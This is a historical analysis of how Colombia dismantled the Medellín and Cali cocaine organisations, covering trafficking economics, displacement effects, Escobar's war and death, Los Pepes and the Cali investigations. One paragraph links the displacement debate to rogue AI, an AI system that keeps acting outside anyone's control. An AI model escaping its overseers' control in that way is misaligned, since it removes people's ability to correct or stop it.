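# The dismantling of the Medellín and Cali cartels and the shift of cocaine trafficking to Mexico

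## The cocaine trade in the 1980s and the dispute over what enforcement did to it

Cocaine is a stimulant made from the leaves of coca, a bush that grows in the Andes. In the 1980s two Colombian organisations, one based in Medellín and the other in Cali, ran most of the world's cocaine trade and sold mainly to the United States. Between 1989 and 1996 the Colombian state, with American help, destroyed both, mainly by capturing, extraditing or killing their leaders, an approach drug agencies call the kingpin strategy. Mexican groups then became the strongest traffickers, and the world now produces more cocaine than ever. Experts still disagree about whether the campaign failed, partly because they are asking different questions and partly because the data are poor.

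### From the leaf to Florida

Most of the coca of the 1980s grew in Peru and Bolivia, not in Colombia. Kennedy, Reuter and Riley (1994), in *A Simple Economic Model of Cocaine Production*, a study from the American research institute RAND, reconstructed the whole production chain for 1989. By their figures, a kilo of cocaine took about a third of a tonne of Peruvian leaf, and a hectare of Peruvian hillside grew enough leaf in a year for roughly three and a half kilos. Labourers soaked the leaf in pits with kerosene, sulphuric acid and lime, then mashed it into a grey-white paste. A second round of chemicals removed impurities from the paste, leaving cocaine base. The work required cheap supplies, many labourers and one person who knew the process.

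Peruvian producers sent about 95 percent of their base to Colombia, and Bolivian producers sent about 65 percent of theirs. Laboratories in remote parts of Colombia turned the base into cocaine hydrochloride, the white powder that users buy. The owners built these laboratories to be mobile and kept spare ones, so that losing several would not stop production.

Most cocaine travelled the last leg to the United States by air. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) report *Worldwide Cocaine Trafficking Trends* (1985) estimated from seizures that private aircraft carried 62 percent of the cocaine reaching the country in 1984, and land transport 1 percent. Pilots fitted extra fuel tanks to fly from Colombia without stopping. Florida was the main point of entry, and Miami was the centre of wholesale trade and finance.

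Kennedy and colleagues also followed the price. For each stage they gave the 1989 cost of enough material to make one kilo of cocaine:

| Stage | Price per kilo of cocaine |
|---|---|
| Coca leaf | $500 |
| Paste | $1,000 |
| Base | $1,500 |
| Cocaine, wholesale in the Andes | $3,900 |
| Cocaine, on import to the United States | $15,000 |
| Cocaine, on the street | $135,000 |

The price farmers received for coca leaf was less than half a percent of what users paid for cocaine. Almost nine-tenths of the final price was added inside the United States, but many people shared that money because a load might change hands five times between the importer and the user. Smuggling added less to the price, but far fewer people shared the proceeds. A 250-kilo planeload gained about $2.8 million in value by crossing the Caribbean, and *Sealing the Borders* (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988) gives $250,000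 as a plausible fee for the pilot. Nearly all of this was payment for risk, since the study notes that moving a kilo would cost a few dollars if smugglers could use parcel post.

Reuter and colleagues estimated that smuggling accounted for only about 10 percent of the price users paid, so even a large rise in smugglers' costs would barely raise that price. They tested this in a simulation of eleven smuggling routes, with authorities catching a fifth of the shipments on each. When they raised the rate to a half on five of the routes, the simulated smugglers shifted towards the others. Total smuggling costs rose 38 percent, but the cost of getting cocaine to the user rose only about 4 percent.

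This reasoning assumes that an extra dollar at the border adds a dollar or two to the street price. If dealers instead mark up by a percentage, a 10 percent rise in the export price could raise the user's price by roughly 10 percent, and Kennedy and colleagues concede that attacking production abroad might then work better than their model suggests.

### Medellín and Cali

*Cocaine's Long March North, 1900–2010* (Gootenberg, 2012) traces the Colombians' late rise in the cocaine trade to 1973, when General Pinochet seized power in Chile and his government jailed or expelled the Chilean traffickers who had led the trade. Colombians had been working for the Chileans as small-time couriers. Within a few years, smugglers from Medellín, among them Pablo Escobar and the Ochoa brothers, had reorganised and greatly enlarged the trade, flying and shipping cocaine through the Caribbean islands. The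 Cali group, based near Colombia's Pacific port of Buenaventura, formed around families such as the Rodríguez Orejuelas and the Herreras.

The DEA's fiftieth-anniversary history describes the Cali organisation as less visible, less violent and more businesslike than Medellín. Cali worked through cells whose members knew little of one another, and it built up its strength in the cities of the American northeast. Escobar's Medellín organisation answered pressure with bombs and assassinations, which is largely why the state went after it first. Gootenberg attributes about 80 percent of the trade to Medellín until the early 1990s. That is hard to reconcile with Cali already taking over northeastern markets in the late 1980s, and outsiders could only guess at either organisation's share.

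"Cartel" is a loose word for the Medellín and Cali organisations. Economists use it for a group of sellers who agree to hold back supply to keep the price up. The Colombians did not do this, or tried and failed, since the price of cocaine collapsed during their best years. Gootenberg calls the term an "ideological misnomer" for what were regional, family-based businesses with shifting partnerships and subcontractors. The name stuck, and people now use it for almost any large trafficking organisation.

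According to Gootenberg, smugglers brought about one tonne of cocaine to the United States in 1970 and about 100 tonnes in 1980, and a decade later the trade had a capacity of around 1,000 tonnes. The last figure is not directly comparable with the 1980 one, because it measures what producers could have made rather than what was shipped. Kennedy and colleagues, using deliberately conservative crop figures, put the maximum for 1989 at 736 tonnes. Over the 1980s the wholesale price in South Florida fell from about $60,000 a kilo to $15,000. The rise in quantity and the fall in price mean that supply was growing faster than demand, even as American spending on interdiction (seizing drugs and stopping smugglers on their way to the buyer) more than doubled.

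### Balloons, cockroaches and niches

In March 1984 Colombian authorities raided Tranquilandia, a laboratory complex in the southern jungle, and seized about ten tonnes of cocaine and base along with 10,000 barrels of chemicals. Colombia was also restricting imports of ether, which is needed for the last stage of refining. By the end of the year police had found laboratories in Panama and Venezuela. They also found 21 in the United States, up from 11 in 1983. Eighteen of the 21 were in south Florida, where ether was easier to buy. The DEA concluded that pressure in Colombia had helped push refining abroad.

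Critics of drug enforcement call this the balloon effect, after the way a balloon squeezed in one place bulges in another. Windle and Farrell (2012), in *Popping the Balloon Effect*, point out that the metaphor implies enforcement never reduces the total trade, since squeezing a balloon doesn't change the amount of air in it. A more neutral term is displacement, which means the movement of the targeted activity to another place, route, method or group because of enforcement. Displacement can be partial, and its extent is measured by the displacement ratio, which is the rise elsewhere divided by the fall in the targeted place. A ratio of 1 is a pure balloon effect. If Colombia lost 100 tonnes of refining capacity to raids while Panama and Florida together gained 40, the ratio would be 0.4 and total capacity would fall by 60 tonnes.

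Nobody can compute the ratio for 1984, because the number of captured laboratories depends on where police looked and doesn't show how much cocaine the others made. Prices hint that the trade did lose some supply and didn't simply move, since a kilo in Miami rose from as little as $16,000 that spring to between $33,000 and $38,000 by December. By the end of the decade the price was back to about $15,000, so whatever the raids achieved did not last.

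Displacement takes several forms. Farmers can plant coca in another valley. Smugglers can send cocaine by another route, or keep the route and hide the drug differently. New people can also take over a business whose owners are in prison. In *Displacement effects of supply‐reduction policies in Latin America*, Garzon Vergara (2016) uses "balloon effect" only for an activity that changes location and "cockroach effect" for criminal groups that move to new territory. The two need not occur together. The Chilean traffickers of 1973 went to jail or into exile, and other people continued their trade in Colombia.

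Windle and Farrell think the balloon is mostly a bad metaphor. They cite a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention, which found no displacement in 68 of them and complete displacement in none. They add that traffickers who have to move lose time, contacts and their preferred location, and that a crackdown sometimes deters offenders it did not target. These points are reasonable, but the review is weaker evidence about cocaine than it looks, because most crime prevention deals with offences like burglary, which have no market price to rise when some are prevented. Destroying cocaine raises its price, which rewards anyone, anywhere, who can replace it. Windle and Farrell acknowledge this mechanism and say that much of the research on drugs remains to be done.

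How far an activity recovers after enforcement depends a good deal on its niche, the conditions that make it profitable and let it survive no matter who carries it out. The cocaine trade needs buyers, profit and places outside state control, and such places were plentiful in the 1980s. Kennedy and colleagues treat land for coca as free, because governments had given remote plots to settlers, or settlers had taken them and no official was strong enough to object. They thought growers could very easily expand the area under coca fiftyfold. Arresting a trafficker leaves this niche open for the next one. The niche has limits, however, because the trade cannot settle in a valley that has no route to buyers or whose police cannot be bribed or frightened away.

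### Why the figures are rough

Anyone who wants to know whether the trade shrank or moved has to lean on three kinds of numbers, and each has serious faults.

Analysts estimate potential production, the pure cocaine that a year's coca crop could yield before seizures, by multiplying the area under coca, the leaf harvested per hectare, the cocaine content of the leaf and the share of that cocaine that laboratories recover. If each of the four inputs is 20 percent too high, the estimate is about double the true figure. The inputs for the 1980s were poor. Peru was the world's largest coca grower, yet the DEA based its 1985 figure for the cocaine content of Peruvian leaf on four samples. Kennedy and colleagues relied on the US State Department's yearly report, which gave some of the lowest estimates, and they cite another source whose figure for Peru's leaf harvest was nearly 50 percent higher.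 Peruvian politicians spoke of up to 360,000 hectares of coca when the official number was about 120,000, possibly because a bigger problem attracts more aid.

Even an accurate measure of the area planted with coca can mislead about how much cocaine is produced. According to *The War on Illegal Drug Production and Trafficking* (2026), Colombian growers and refiners got about 4.3 kilos of cocaine from a hectare before 2000 and about 6.7 kilos between 2005 and 2008, thanks to stronger plants, denser planting and better chemistry. At the higher yield, fields could shrink by a third with hardly any loss of cocaine. The area itself is still disputed, despite satellites and decades of practice. Parada Lugo (2026) reports in *Colombian government reconciles with the UN, publishes 2024 report on illicit crops* that Colombia's government spent a year disputing the United Nations' methods before it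 accepted that coca cultivation had grown 3.5 percent in 2024.

Although seizures are easier to count, they are harder to interpret. A record haul can result from better policing, more traffic or a lucky tip. American interdiction agencies seized less than two tonnes of cocaine in 1981 and more than 25 in 1985, yet over the same years estimated imports rose 150 percent and the price dropped. Reuter and colleagues call the quantity seized a flawed indicator because seizures may fall even when enforcement hurts smugglers by driving them to safer and more expensive methods.

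Prices are probably the best of the three, since scarcity ought to raise them. But dealers give large discounts for quantity, so an average price depends on the mix of sales behind it. *The Price of Cocaine, Heroin and Marijuana, 1981–1993* warns that any cut-off between retail and wholesale puts some sales on the wrong side, and that a change in the mix can look like a change in price. Purity matters even more. A gram on the street cost roughly $100 in 1985, at about 35 percent purity, and still about $100 in 1987, when the DEA put purity at 55 percent, so the price of a pure gram had fallen from about $290 to about $180. Comparing single dates can also mislead. Because of the Miami swing of 1984, a comparison of that spring with the end of the decade would show almost no fall in price.

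### Three views of the history

The evidence leaves room for three accounts of the campaign. The first is that it succeeded, because Colombia set out to break two organisations that threatened the state and did so. The second, which Gootenberg argues, is that enforcement only moved the trade, first from Medellín to Cali and then to Mexico, and left it larger and more violent at each step. The third is that enforcement displaces only part of the trade, and that how much moves depends on conditions such as prices, geography and the strength of neighbouring states. The first two can both be true, since a government can defeat its most dangerous enemies without reducing the supply of cocaine.

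The same dispute bears on rogue AI, meaning an AI system that keeps running and acting outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for it. If one country or computing platform suppressed such a system, would it or others like it appear elsewhere, and how much of the original problem would return?

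## The case for success: the defeat of Pablo Escobar

The case for success rests on what the campaign did for the Colombian state. American intelligence agencies at the time treated that as a separate question from the supply of cocaine. The National Security Archive's *bloody, expensive, and prolonged coercive effort* (2022), a selection of declassified documents from a private archive in Washington, includes an estimate from late in President Virgilio Barco's 1986–1990 term. The agencies judged drug traffickers the greatest threat to Colombia's political stability over the next two years, but thought the campaign was unlikely to affect the American drug market much because traffickers in other countries would "take up the slack".

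### Escobar's expulsion from politics

In 1982 Escobar won election as an alternate member of the lower house of Colombia's Congress. Gootenberg describes the traffickers of these years as a rising business class seeking acceptance. They financed candidates, paid for charity in Medellín and offered the state truces and money. They could usually get what they wanted with bribes, and used violence mainly to protect themselves from police and informers.

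The arrangement broke down after Rodrigo Lara Bonilla became justice minister in 1983. He publicly accused Escobar of trafficking and drove him out of Congress and out of politics. Escobar's gunmen shot Lara Bonilla dead in Bogotá on 30 April 1984.

The murder also led President Belisario Betancur to begin extraditing Colombians to the United States. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1979 that let each send suspects to the other for trial, but Betancur had declined to hand over Colombians. Colombia sent the first suspects within a year of the murder. Traffickers feared extradition more than anything a Colombian court could do to them, because they could not easily bribe or kill an American judge.

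### The war over extradition

Spanish police arrested Jorge Luis Ochoa, one of the organisation's leaders, in November 1984. According to UCDP's *Medellín Cartel*, an entry in Uppsala University's conflict database, Escobar then formed a group called Los Extraditables, "the extraditable ones". Nearly all its members came from the Medellín organisation. They wanted the government to abandon the extradition treaty and grant the leaders an amnesty. The DEA holds the organisation responsible for murdering dozens of officials in this fight and bribing many more.

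In February 1987, police captured Carlos Lehder, who had pioneered the smuggling flights through the Bahamas, and Colombia extradited him to the United States. UCDP repeats an allegation that Escobar had tipped off the police. In June, Colombia's Supreme Court, whose judges had faced death threats for years, struck down the law that put the extradition treaty into force, and extraditions stopped. At the end of the year, a Colombian prison released Jorge Luis Ochoa only weeks after police had recaptured him.

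The release alarmed Washington. At a meeting of senior American officials, a Justice Department official asked whether Colombia still had a government they could deal with, according to minutes also in the National Security Archive's collection. The others agreed that they had little choice. The DEA's chief of operations wanted the Colombians to seize traffickers' property and raid the big laboratories, partly to show that extradition was not the only weapon. By then the campaign had lasted nearly four years, and the traffickers were ahead.

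Gootenberg partly blames the United States for what followed. He argues that open war between the organisation and the state began after 1987 because US pressure for extradition undercut Colombian attempts at a political compromise. He may be right that a compromise would have saved lives, but the traffickers had already killed a justice minister by then, before Colombia had extradited anyone under the treaty.

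### The bombings of 1989

Luis Carlos Galán, the favourite to win the 1990 presidential election, supported extradition. On 18 August 1989 gunmen killed him at a campaign rally in Soacha, just outside Bogotá. Barco restored extradition by emergency decree the same night, without waiting for a treaty that the courts would accept.

Los Extraditables declared "absolute and total war". According to UCDP, they mainly attacked civilians, usually with bombs and in large cities. On 27 November a bomb destroyed an Avianca airliner shortly after it left Bogotá, killing all 107 people on board. The bombers apparently hoped to kill César Gaviria, who had replaced Galán as a candidate and was not on the flight. In December a truck bomb outside the security service's headquarters in Bogotá killed dozens more.

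These months are the best evidence that the organisation threatened the state as well as the law. Its leaders were killing politicians and airline passengers to force the government to end extradition. Barco's government went on extraditing suspects, and on 15 December police killed José Gonzalo Rodríguez Gacha, who ranked with Escobar among the organisation's most violent leaders.

### A bargain with the traffickers

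Gaviria won the election and took office in August 1990. Within a month he offered shorter sentences and protection from extradition to traffickers who surrendered and confessed to a crime. Meanwhile, Escobar's men were kidnapping journalists and relatives of politicians to press for better terms.

Three Ochoa brothers accepted. Fabio surrendered in December 1990, Jorge Luis in January 1991 and Juan David in February. In January 1991, police killed David Ricardo Prisco, Escobar's chief assassin, and his brother Armando. The authorities wanted the Priscos for ordering nine assassinations, including Lara Bonilla's, and the murders of 50 Medellín police officers.

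Police pressure made prison look attractive to the Ochoas, but they surrendered because the government had given up extradition to the United States, the punishment they feared most. Jorge Luis and Juan David Ochoa were free after about five years, while Lehder, whom Colombia had extradited, spent more than thirty in American prisons. It is therefore only partly fair for the DEA to list the surrenders among the results of law enforcement.

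Escobar held out for a stronger guarantee than a decree, which the next president could cancel. An elected assembly was writing a new constitution, and on 19 June 1991 it voted to ban the extradition of Colombians by birth. Escobar surrendered that day. Even the DEA, which otherwise describes these years as steady progress, calls the ban a major victory for the Medellín organisation. The ban also protected every other Colombian trafficker, including the leaders of the Cali organisation, and Colombia did not lift it until 1997, four years after Escobar's death.

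In return, the government had the most wanted man in the country in custody, but in a prison whose construction he had ordered himself, La Catedral, on a hillside above Envigado, near Medellín. Under the agreement, army guards and bodyguards of his own choosing handled security. The DEA describes his stay as a golden age in which he ran his business without fear of the police or his rivals. InSight Crime, a research group that studies organised crime, reports in its timeline *Evolution of homicides in Medellin 1970 2022* (2023) that he ordered car bombs from inside.

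Escobar also used the prison to discipline his partners. According to the DEA, he ordered the murder of 22 associates, and his men tortured and killed one or two of them in the prison and buried them in its grounds. When the government confirmed this in July 1992, it decided to move him to a more secure jail in Bogotá. Someone warned him, and he walked out. Prosecutors later charged 28 guards with helping him. The American embassy agreed with the decision to move him but called its execution an example of "unbelievable incompetence" and considered corruption the decisive cause of the failure.

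The bargain failed with Escobar after thirteen months, although it did take the Ochoas out of the fight without violence. Its defenders can fairly add that it was Escobar who broke the deal, not the state, so few Colombians were willing to argue for offering him another.

### The hunt

The government assigned the Search Bloc, a special police unit based in Medellín, to find Escobar. General Octavio Vargas headed it, and Colonel Hugo Martínez directed its operations.

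The DEA worked with the unit, as did the Joint Special Operations Command, which handles the American military's most secret missions. American C-130 aircraft flew over Colombia with eavesdropping equipment. When a Colombian court challenged the flights, Gaviria replied that the planes carried no weapons and that the police needed the technical help. The embassy suspected early on that publicity about the flights had "spooked" its target.

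The hunt lasted seventeen months. By the spring of 1993 the organisation was mounting fewer attacks, and by July Escobar's relatives had scattered abroad. Colombian officials denied rumours that they were negotiating another surrender. On 2 December electronic direction-finding equipment located Escobar in a house in Medellín. He and a bodyguard tried to escape across the neighbouring roofs, and police shot both men dead, in what the DEA calls a firefight and Gootenberg calls a targeted killing.

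### What changed after Escobar

The organisation collapsed with the loss of its leaders. Lehder was in an American prison, Rodríguez Gacha was dead and the three Ochoas were in Colombian custody. Fabio Ochoa returned to trafficking after his release, and an American court sentenced him to thirty years in prison for it. UCDP records that Los Extraditables dissolved after Escobar's death, although a letter in the group's name that December threatened Gaviria with assassination. He finished his term unharmed.

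Traffickers learned from Escobar's death that declaring war on the state was bad for business. No later trafficker tried to bomb Colombia into changing its constitution, and Gootenberg observes that the country's later smuggling networks avoid political violence as part of their camouflage. His observation is strong support for the success view because he is a critic who thinks the campaign did not really work.

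The record on murder in Medellín is harder to read. Gootenberg reports that homicides there rose from 730 in 1980 to 5,300 in 1990. García, Giraldo and colleagues (2012), in *Treinta años de homicidios en Medellín, Colombia, 1979-2008*, used forensic records to reconstruct a longer series and put the peak at 6,658 in 1991, or 388 for every 100,000 inhabitants. Homicide accounted for 42 percent of all deaths in the city that year. InSight Crime's figures run slightly higher but have the same shape:

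| Year | Homicides | Per 100,000 people | Events in Medellín |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1,218 | 76 | Murder of Lara Bonilla starts the war with the state |
| 1991 | 6,809 | 396 | Escobar surrenders |
| 1992 | 6,232 | 355 | Escobar escapes |
| 1993 | 5,793 | 323 | Police kill Escobar |
| 1994 | 5,231 | 286 | Some neighbourhood militias disarm |
| 1995 | 4,538 | 242 | Gangs agree non-aggression pacts |
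| 1997 | 3,603 | 185 | Paramilitaries arrive |
| 2002 | 3,829 | 180 | Rival paramilitary groups fight for the city |
| 2003 | 2,007 | 93 | Don Berna, a crime boss, restricts killing |
| 2008 | 1,045 | 46 | Colombia extradites Don Berna |
| 2011 | 1,651 | 70 | Gang leaders fight to succeed him |
| 2022 | 391 | 16 | Government proposes talks with armed groups |

Homicides were a third lower in 1995 than in 1991, and the long rise of the 1980s never resumed. Defenders of the campaign can point to the timing, because homicides began to fall while the state was dismantling the organisation. But they fell by roughly the same amount each year from 1991 to 1995, with no visible change in the trend when Escobar died, and remained far above their earlier level. García and colleagues count 4,122 homicides in the five years from 1979 to 1983, 27,568 in the five years to 1993 and 18,846 in the next five.

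It is also unclear how many of the dead were Escobar's victims. Officials had recorded a likely motive in only 591 of the 3,414 cases that García and colleagues sampled, and the motive is missing in 87 percent of cases from 1989 to 1993. Revenge was the most common recorded motive overall, followed by robbery, though robbery was the most common between 1989 and 1993. Colombia Reports' *‘Love for Medellin’* (2020), an article on an English-language news site, cites multiple studies to argue that death squads killed more residents than the Medellín organisation did between 1988 and 1993, under a policy of killing at least ten young people for every dead police officer. Because so many motives are unknown, the forensic data can neither confirm this claim nor rule it out. Stephens (2014), in a thesis on popular accounts of Escobar's life, argues more mildly that Colombians have exaggerated his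 personal responsibility for the violence and wrongly treat him as the organisation's one true leader, which makes a complicated history easier to tell. If so, his death could not have ended most of the killing.

The largest drop in the table came a decade after Escobar's death, when homicides fell by almost half between 2002 and 2003. By then Diego Fernando Murillo, known as Don Berna, controlled organised crime in Medellín, and he ordered the gangs not to kill anyone without his permission so that the authorities would leave them alone. After his extradition in 2008 the gangs fought over the succession, and homicides rose again. The police deserve some credit for the lower figures, but a good part of the peace of the 2000s was due to Murillo's restriction on killings.

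Medellín is now safer than it has been in decades. Semana's *Septiembre fue el mes menos violento de los últimos 50 años* (2026) reports five homicides in September 2026, the lowest monthly figure in fifty years by the city's count, and a projected homicide rate for the year of 9.24 per 100,000, about a fortieth of the rate in the early 1990s. The mayor's office credits policing. *¿Quién sostiene el orden en Medellín?*, Germán Valencia's analysis for the Colombian research foundation Pares, weighs that explanation against two others. One is the government's talks with the gangs. The other is that gangs keep their neighbourhoods quiet to protect their income, and can still threaten and extort residents without killing many of them. The analysis notes that the rate has fallen under several mayors with different policies. That makes it hard to credit any one mayor, and harder still to credit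 a police operation that ended in 1993.

### Los Pepes

The main objection to the success story is that other traffickers helped to defeat Escobar. Early in 1993 a group calling itself Los Pepes, short for "people persecuted by Pablo Escobar", began killing his associates and bombing his family's property. Some of its members were his former partners. The American embassy first guessed that the bombers belonged to the Galeano and Moncada organisation, whose two leaders Escobar had murdered. Don Berna was also a member. The group's chief of operations was Fidel Castaño, a trafficker who commanded a private army against Colombia's left-wing guerrillas.

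The National Security Archive (2008) published 36 declassified American documents on the hunt and its aftermath. The most detailed is an embassy cable of August 1993, which draws on intelligence sources close to Gaviria's inner circle. According to those sources, the head of the national police, General Miguel Antonio Gómez Padilla, said at a meeting in April that he had told a senior intelligence officer to keep in contact with Castaño to collect intelligence. A few days later Gaviria ordered an end to cooperation with Los Pepes. He ordered the commander of police intelligence to tell the group to dissolve, and the embassy took his choice of messenger as a sign that he believed police officials were in contact with the group.

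Los Pepes announced that they were disbanding. Escobar wrote to the chief prosecutor, Gustavo de Greiff, that this was a trick, and in June the embassy thought so too, since the attacks were continuing. By August de Greiff had what the cable describes as "very good" evidence that key members of the Search Bloc had taken part in Los Pepes' crimes.

A State Department intelligence profile of Castaño from May 1994 states without qualification that the Cali organisation financed Los Pepes. It says only that some senior police officials "reportedly" gave tacit support and that Castaño "reportedly" acted as a go-between for Cali and the men hunting Escobar. The profile is an intelligence judgement, not a court's finding, but it is consistent with the rest of the record.

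Together, the documents show that the police deliberately stayed in contact with a paramilitary leader whose group was murdering people, and that the president knew of the contact by April 1993. They also show that American officials knew a good deal by August and continued to support the hunt until December. In October the State Department did press for the removal of one task force member over alleged human rights abuses, but Ambassador Morris Busby replied that his review of the embassy's intelligence and operations traffic had turned up "nothing extraordinary".

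What the police gave Castaño in return is less certain. The National Security Archive concludes that information passed in both directions, but Gómez Padilla reportedly described collecting intelligence. The clearest evidence in the collection that police also provided information is a CIA report that the defence minister, Rafael Pardo, was worried that police were supplying Los Pepes. Pardo was well placed to judge, but the report records his concern rather than a direct observation.

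It is also unknown whether American intelligence reached Los Pepes. The CIA set up a panel in November 1993 to find out, and it finished its work the day after Escobar died. Its members told White House staff that the embassy's task force had kept no record of what it passed to the Colombians. Another source, whose name the CIA censored, had kept a log, which the panel was still trying to get. A congressional aide called the affair one of the most bizarre stories he had heard and asked why the CIA was investigating a matter in which it had a stake. When the Archive published its collection, the panel's conclusions and most American reporting on Los Pepes were still secret, so outsiders could not tell whether any American approved of the arrangement.

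### How much the objection weighs

Los Pepes clearly helped defeat Escobar. In its review of March 1993, the embassy reported that the security forces had killed two of his top lieutenants and Los Pepes another two, and suggested that the combined pressure explained the drop in his attacks. According to the State Department's profile, the group also gave officials information about his whereabouts. Gootenberg reports that many observers saw the campaign as a tacit alliance between the state and Cali's quieter traffickers against an unmanageable rival.

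The DEA's account of the manhunt omits Los Pepes and credits the Colombian police. At the time, Colombian officials publicly rejected "any criminal form of fighting crime", and the government offered rewards for information on Los Pepes. The CIA found no evidence that Gaviria would approve of police support for the group, though its analysts warned that his demand for quick results might push subordinates towards such methods. Defenders of the campaign can also argue that electronic equipment, rather than a tip from Castaño, located Escobar on the last day.

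Gaviria's order to stop matters, but not much, because the attacks continued after it. The embassy wrote that he had to remove the offenders without discrediting the hunt, but these aims conflicted. American military intelligence doubted that his government would pursue Castaño at all while he was useful against the guerrillas. The point about the equipment has some merit, but by then Escobar had only one bodyguard, partly because of Los Pepes.

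The longest-lasting harm may have come from what Castaño and his associates went on to do. The State Department warned in 1994 that he could turn into "a new Escobar", with more military strength and friends in the army and police. He disappeared soon afterwards, and his brother Carlos united Colombia's paramilitary armies as the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia, or AUC. A column from the Comisión Colombiana de Juristas, a human rights organisation, quotes a finding that traces the AUC back through the alliance against Escobar. Colombia's Truth Commission attributed 47 percent of the dead and disappeared in the country's armed conflict to paramilitary groups.

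The hunt for Escobar was not responsible for all of that. According to a 1983 American intelligence paper, some police and military officers probably already had links with Muerte a Secuestradores, a death squad run by traffickers. Ranchers and officers also had their own reasons to back such groups. The Castaños would probably have had an army whatever happened to Escobar, but the hunt gave them contacts, made them useful and gave them some protection from arrest at a time when the state might have moved against them. The National Security Archive notes that Castaño and many others from Los Pepes largely escaped justice. The hunt's harmful consequences include Don Berna's years in charge of Medellín's underworld.

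The police arrested most of Cali's leaders within two years of Escobar's death, which is a better answer to the suspicion that the state was merely doing Cali's work. As early as December 1993, Pardo told Busby that he wanted a unit of about thirty officers, who had all passed lie-detector tests, to go after Cali's four leaders with the same American support the Search Bloc had received. Gómez Padilla, who was resigning in part over Cali's influence in the government, liked the plan but did not want to hand it to his successor, General Vargas, who had just come from the hunt for Escobar. Busby told Gómez Padilla that the embassy was confident Vargas had been in contact with Cali during the hunt, and had wondered whether the purpose was to gather information. Gómez Padilla said it was not.

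## The case for success: the arrest of the Cali leaders and what followed

Escobar had declared war on the Colombian state, whereas the Cali leaders tried to control it through bribery. They bombed no airliners and fought no public war over extradition. The DEA concedes that the government did not pursue them aggressively because they were less violent than the Medellín cartel, and that this let them grow rich almost undisturbed. Their defeat is therefore a test of the campaign separate from Escobar's.

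### How the Cali organisation worked

Four men led the organisation. Gilberto Rodríguez Orejuela, nicknamed the Chess Player, planned its strategy, and his brother Miguel ran its daily business. José Santacruz Londoño set up distribution in the United States, and Helmer "Pacho" Herrera was the main supplier to New York. They had separate staffs and customers, so the "Cali cartel" was an alliance of several firms.

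Kenney's *La capacidad de aprendizaje de las Organizaciones colombianas de narcotráfico*, based partly on interviews with Colombian and American officials, describes about ten core organisations in Colombia. None had more than about two hundred full-time employees, yet together they supplied some 60 percent of the cocaine that reached American and European markets. They handled security, intelligence and coordination themselves, while smaller firms bought and refined the coca base, shipped the cocaine and laundered the money.

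In American cities, separate cells received the cocaine, stored it, sold it wholesale and sent the cash to Colombia. A Colombian headed each cell and reported to superiors there. An arrested cell member could tell the police little about the other cells, but the leaders knew almost everything. According to the DEA, they dictated the details of loads and payments to cell heads every day, and knew each shipment down to the markings on the packages. This control required telephones and written records, which investigators later used against the leaders.

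Some of the records were instruction manuals. An American official told Kenney about one for people who ran stash houses in the United States. It advised them to mow the lawn, go to the cinema on Thursday nights and generally live like a suburban couple in a 1950s television comedy. In Miguel's prison cell, police later found a seventeen-page guide to flying drugs abroad, with sections on choosing an aircraft, avoiding American radar and making sure bribed officials kept their side of the deal.

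The organisation also spied on the police. Taxi drivers in Cali reported suspicious police movements, and Miguel's staff kept a list of the vehicles and number plates of the Search Bloc unit stationed in the city. Corrupt officials passed on court papers and warnings of raids. In the Department of Justice's 2006 *Transcript of Press Conference Announcing Guilty Pleas by Cali Cartel*, John Walters, then the White House director of drug policy, claimed that the organisation monitored telephones and targeted people who called the American embassy in Bogotá.

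Cali's leaders passed as businessmen, and in part they were. The Rodríguez Orejuelas owned more than 400 drugstores across Colombia, which gave them a legitimate income and a way to launder drug money. Walters disputed Cali's reputation as the "peaceful cartel". He blamed one Cali trafficker, Iván Urdinola, and his brother for torturing and murdering more than a hundred people and throwing the bodies into a river. The DEA also connected the organisation to a plot to kill an editor of the New York newspaper *El Diario*, which had printed articles condemning the traffickers. The Cali leaders differed from Escobar mainly in trying bribery first and reserving murder for rivals, witnesses and others whose deaths would not provoke a military response.

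### The case against the American cells

In August 1991 a customs dog at the port of Miami reacted to a cargo of concrete posts that contained about 12 tonnes of cocaine. According to ICE (2005), a history of the case by the agency that inherited it from the US Customs Service, investigators then watched the traffickers for three months and let some deliveries go ahead under surveillance. One of the men they arrested telephoned Miguel Rodríguez while agents recorded the call, and Miguel admitted that the cocaine was his. Miguel then sent lawyers, who persuaded the man to stop cooperating.

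That left the agents with little except a coded list of names and telephone numbers. Breaking the code led them to Harold Ackerman, whom they identified as the coordinator of all Cali's operations in the United States. They tapped his mobile phone in the spring of 1992. The first call they heard was about a seven-ton shipment that had arrived two days earlier under a load of broccoli. The tap ran for only six days, but in that time the agents identified twenty members of the organisation in Miami and obtained ledgers recording $56 million in drug money collected there in ten months. They arrested Ackerman and seven others and seized more than six tonnes of cocaine. A tip from the same investigation led Panamanian officials to another five tonnes, hidden in ceramic tiles.

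Most of Cali's remaining people in South Florida fled the country. One who stayed, Raúl Martí, drove a vehicle registered to a coffee company, so agents began checking the company's imports and in September 1993 found 5.6 tonnes of cocaine in one shipment. According to ICE, the losses in Miami pushed the organisation to send its loads through Mexico instead, where other groups were waiting to profit.

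Investigators next targeted the lawyers, who carried messages between the leaders and prisoners in American jails and had already caused the investigation to lose one witness. In 1994 agents tapped calls made to Miguel's numbers with prepaid phone cards, a kind of wiretap no American court had authorised before. They also placed an undercover source close to the brothers in Colombia. That September they searched six American law firms. In June 1995 a Miami grand jury indicted 59 people, including the four leaders, nine managers and ten lawyers, under the racketeering law, which lets prosecutors charge someone for running a criminal enterprise as well as for individual crimes.

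Meanwhile, the DEA was targeting the cartel's New York cells and its money laundering. In November 1991 it broke up two of Herrera's cells with about a hundred simultaneous wiretaps on mobile phones, and arrested almost a hundred people. In Operation Green Ice, its agents posed as money launderers and moved more than $20 million for the traffickers. They invited Cali's financial managers to meetings in the United States, Italy, Spain and Costa Rica in September 1992, and police arrested seven of them. In a later operation, the American government ran its own bank on the Caribbean island of Anguilla. The organisation trusted the bank enough to ask it to sell a Picasso, a Rubens and a Reynolds.

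These cases barely reduced the supply of cocaine. The Miami investigation led to the seizure of 47.5 tonnes in fifteen years, while the DEA thought Colombian organisations were exporting between 500 and 800 tons a year in the early 1990s. The cases mattered because they produced witnesses, recordings and account books, frightened off experienced managers, and made it harder for the Colombian government to treat the Cali leaders as businessmen with a doubtful reputation.

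### Samper's campaign money and decertification

Ernesto Samper won Colombia's presidential election in June 1994. Within days journalists broadcast recordings of telephone conversations in which the Rodríguez Orejuela brothers discussed giving money to his campaign. Investigators later put the sum at about $6 million. Samper insisted that any money had come in without his knowledge.

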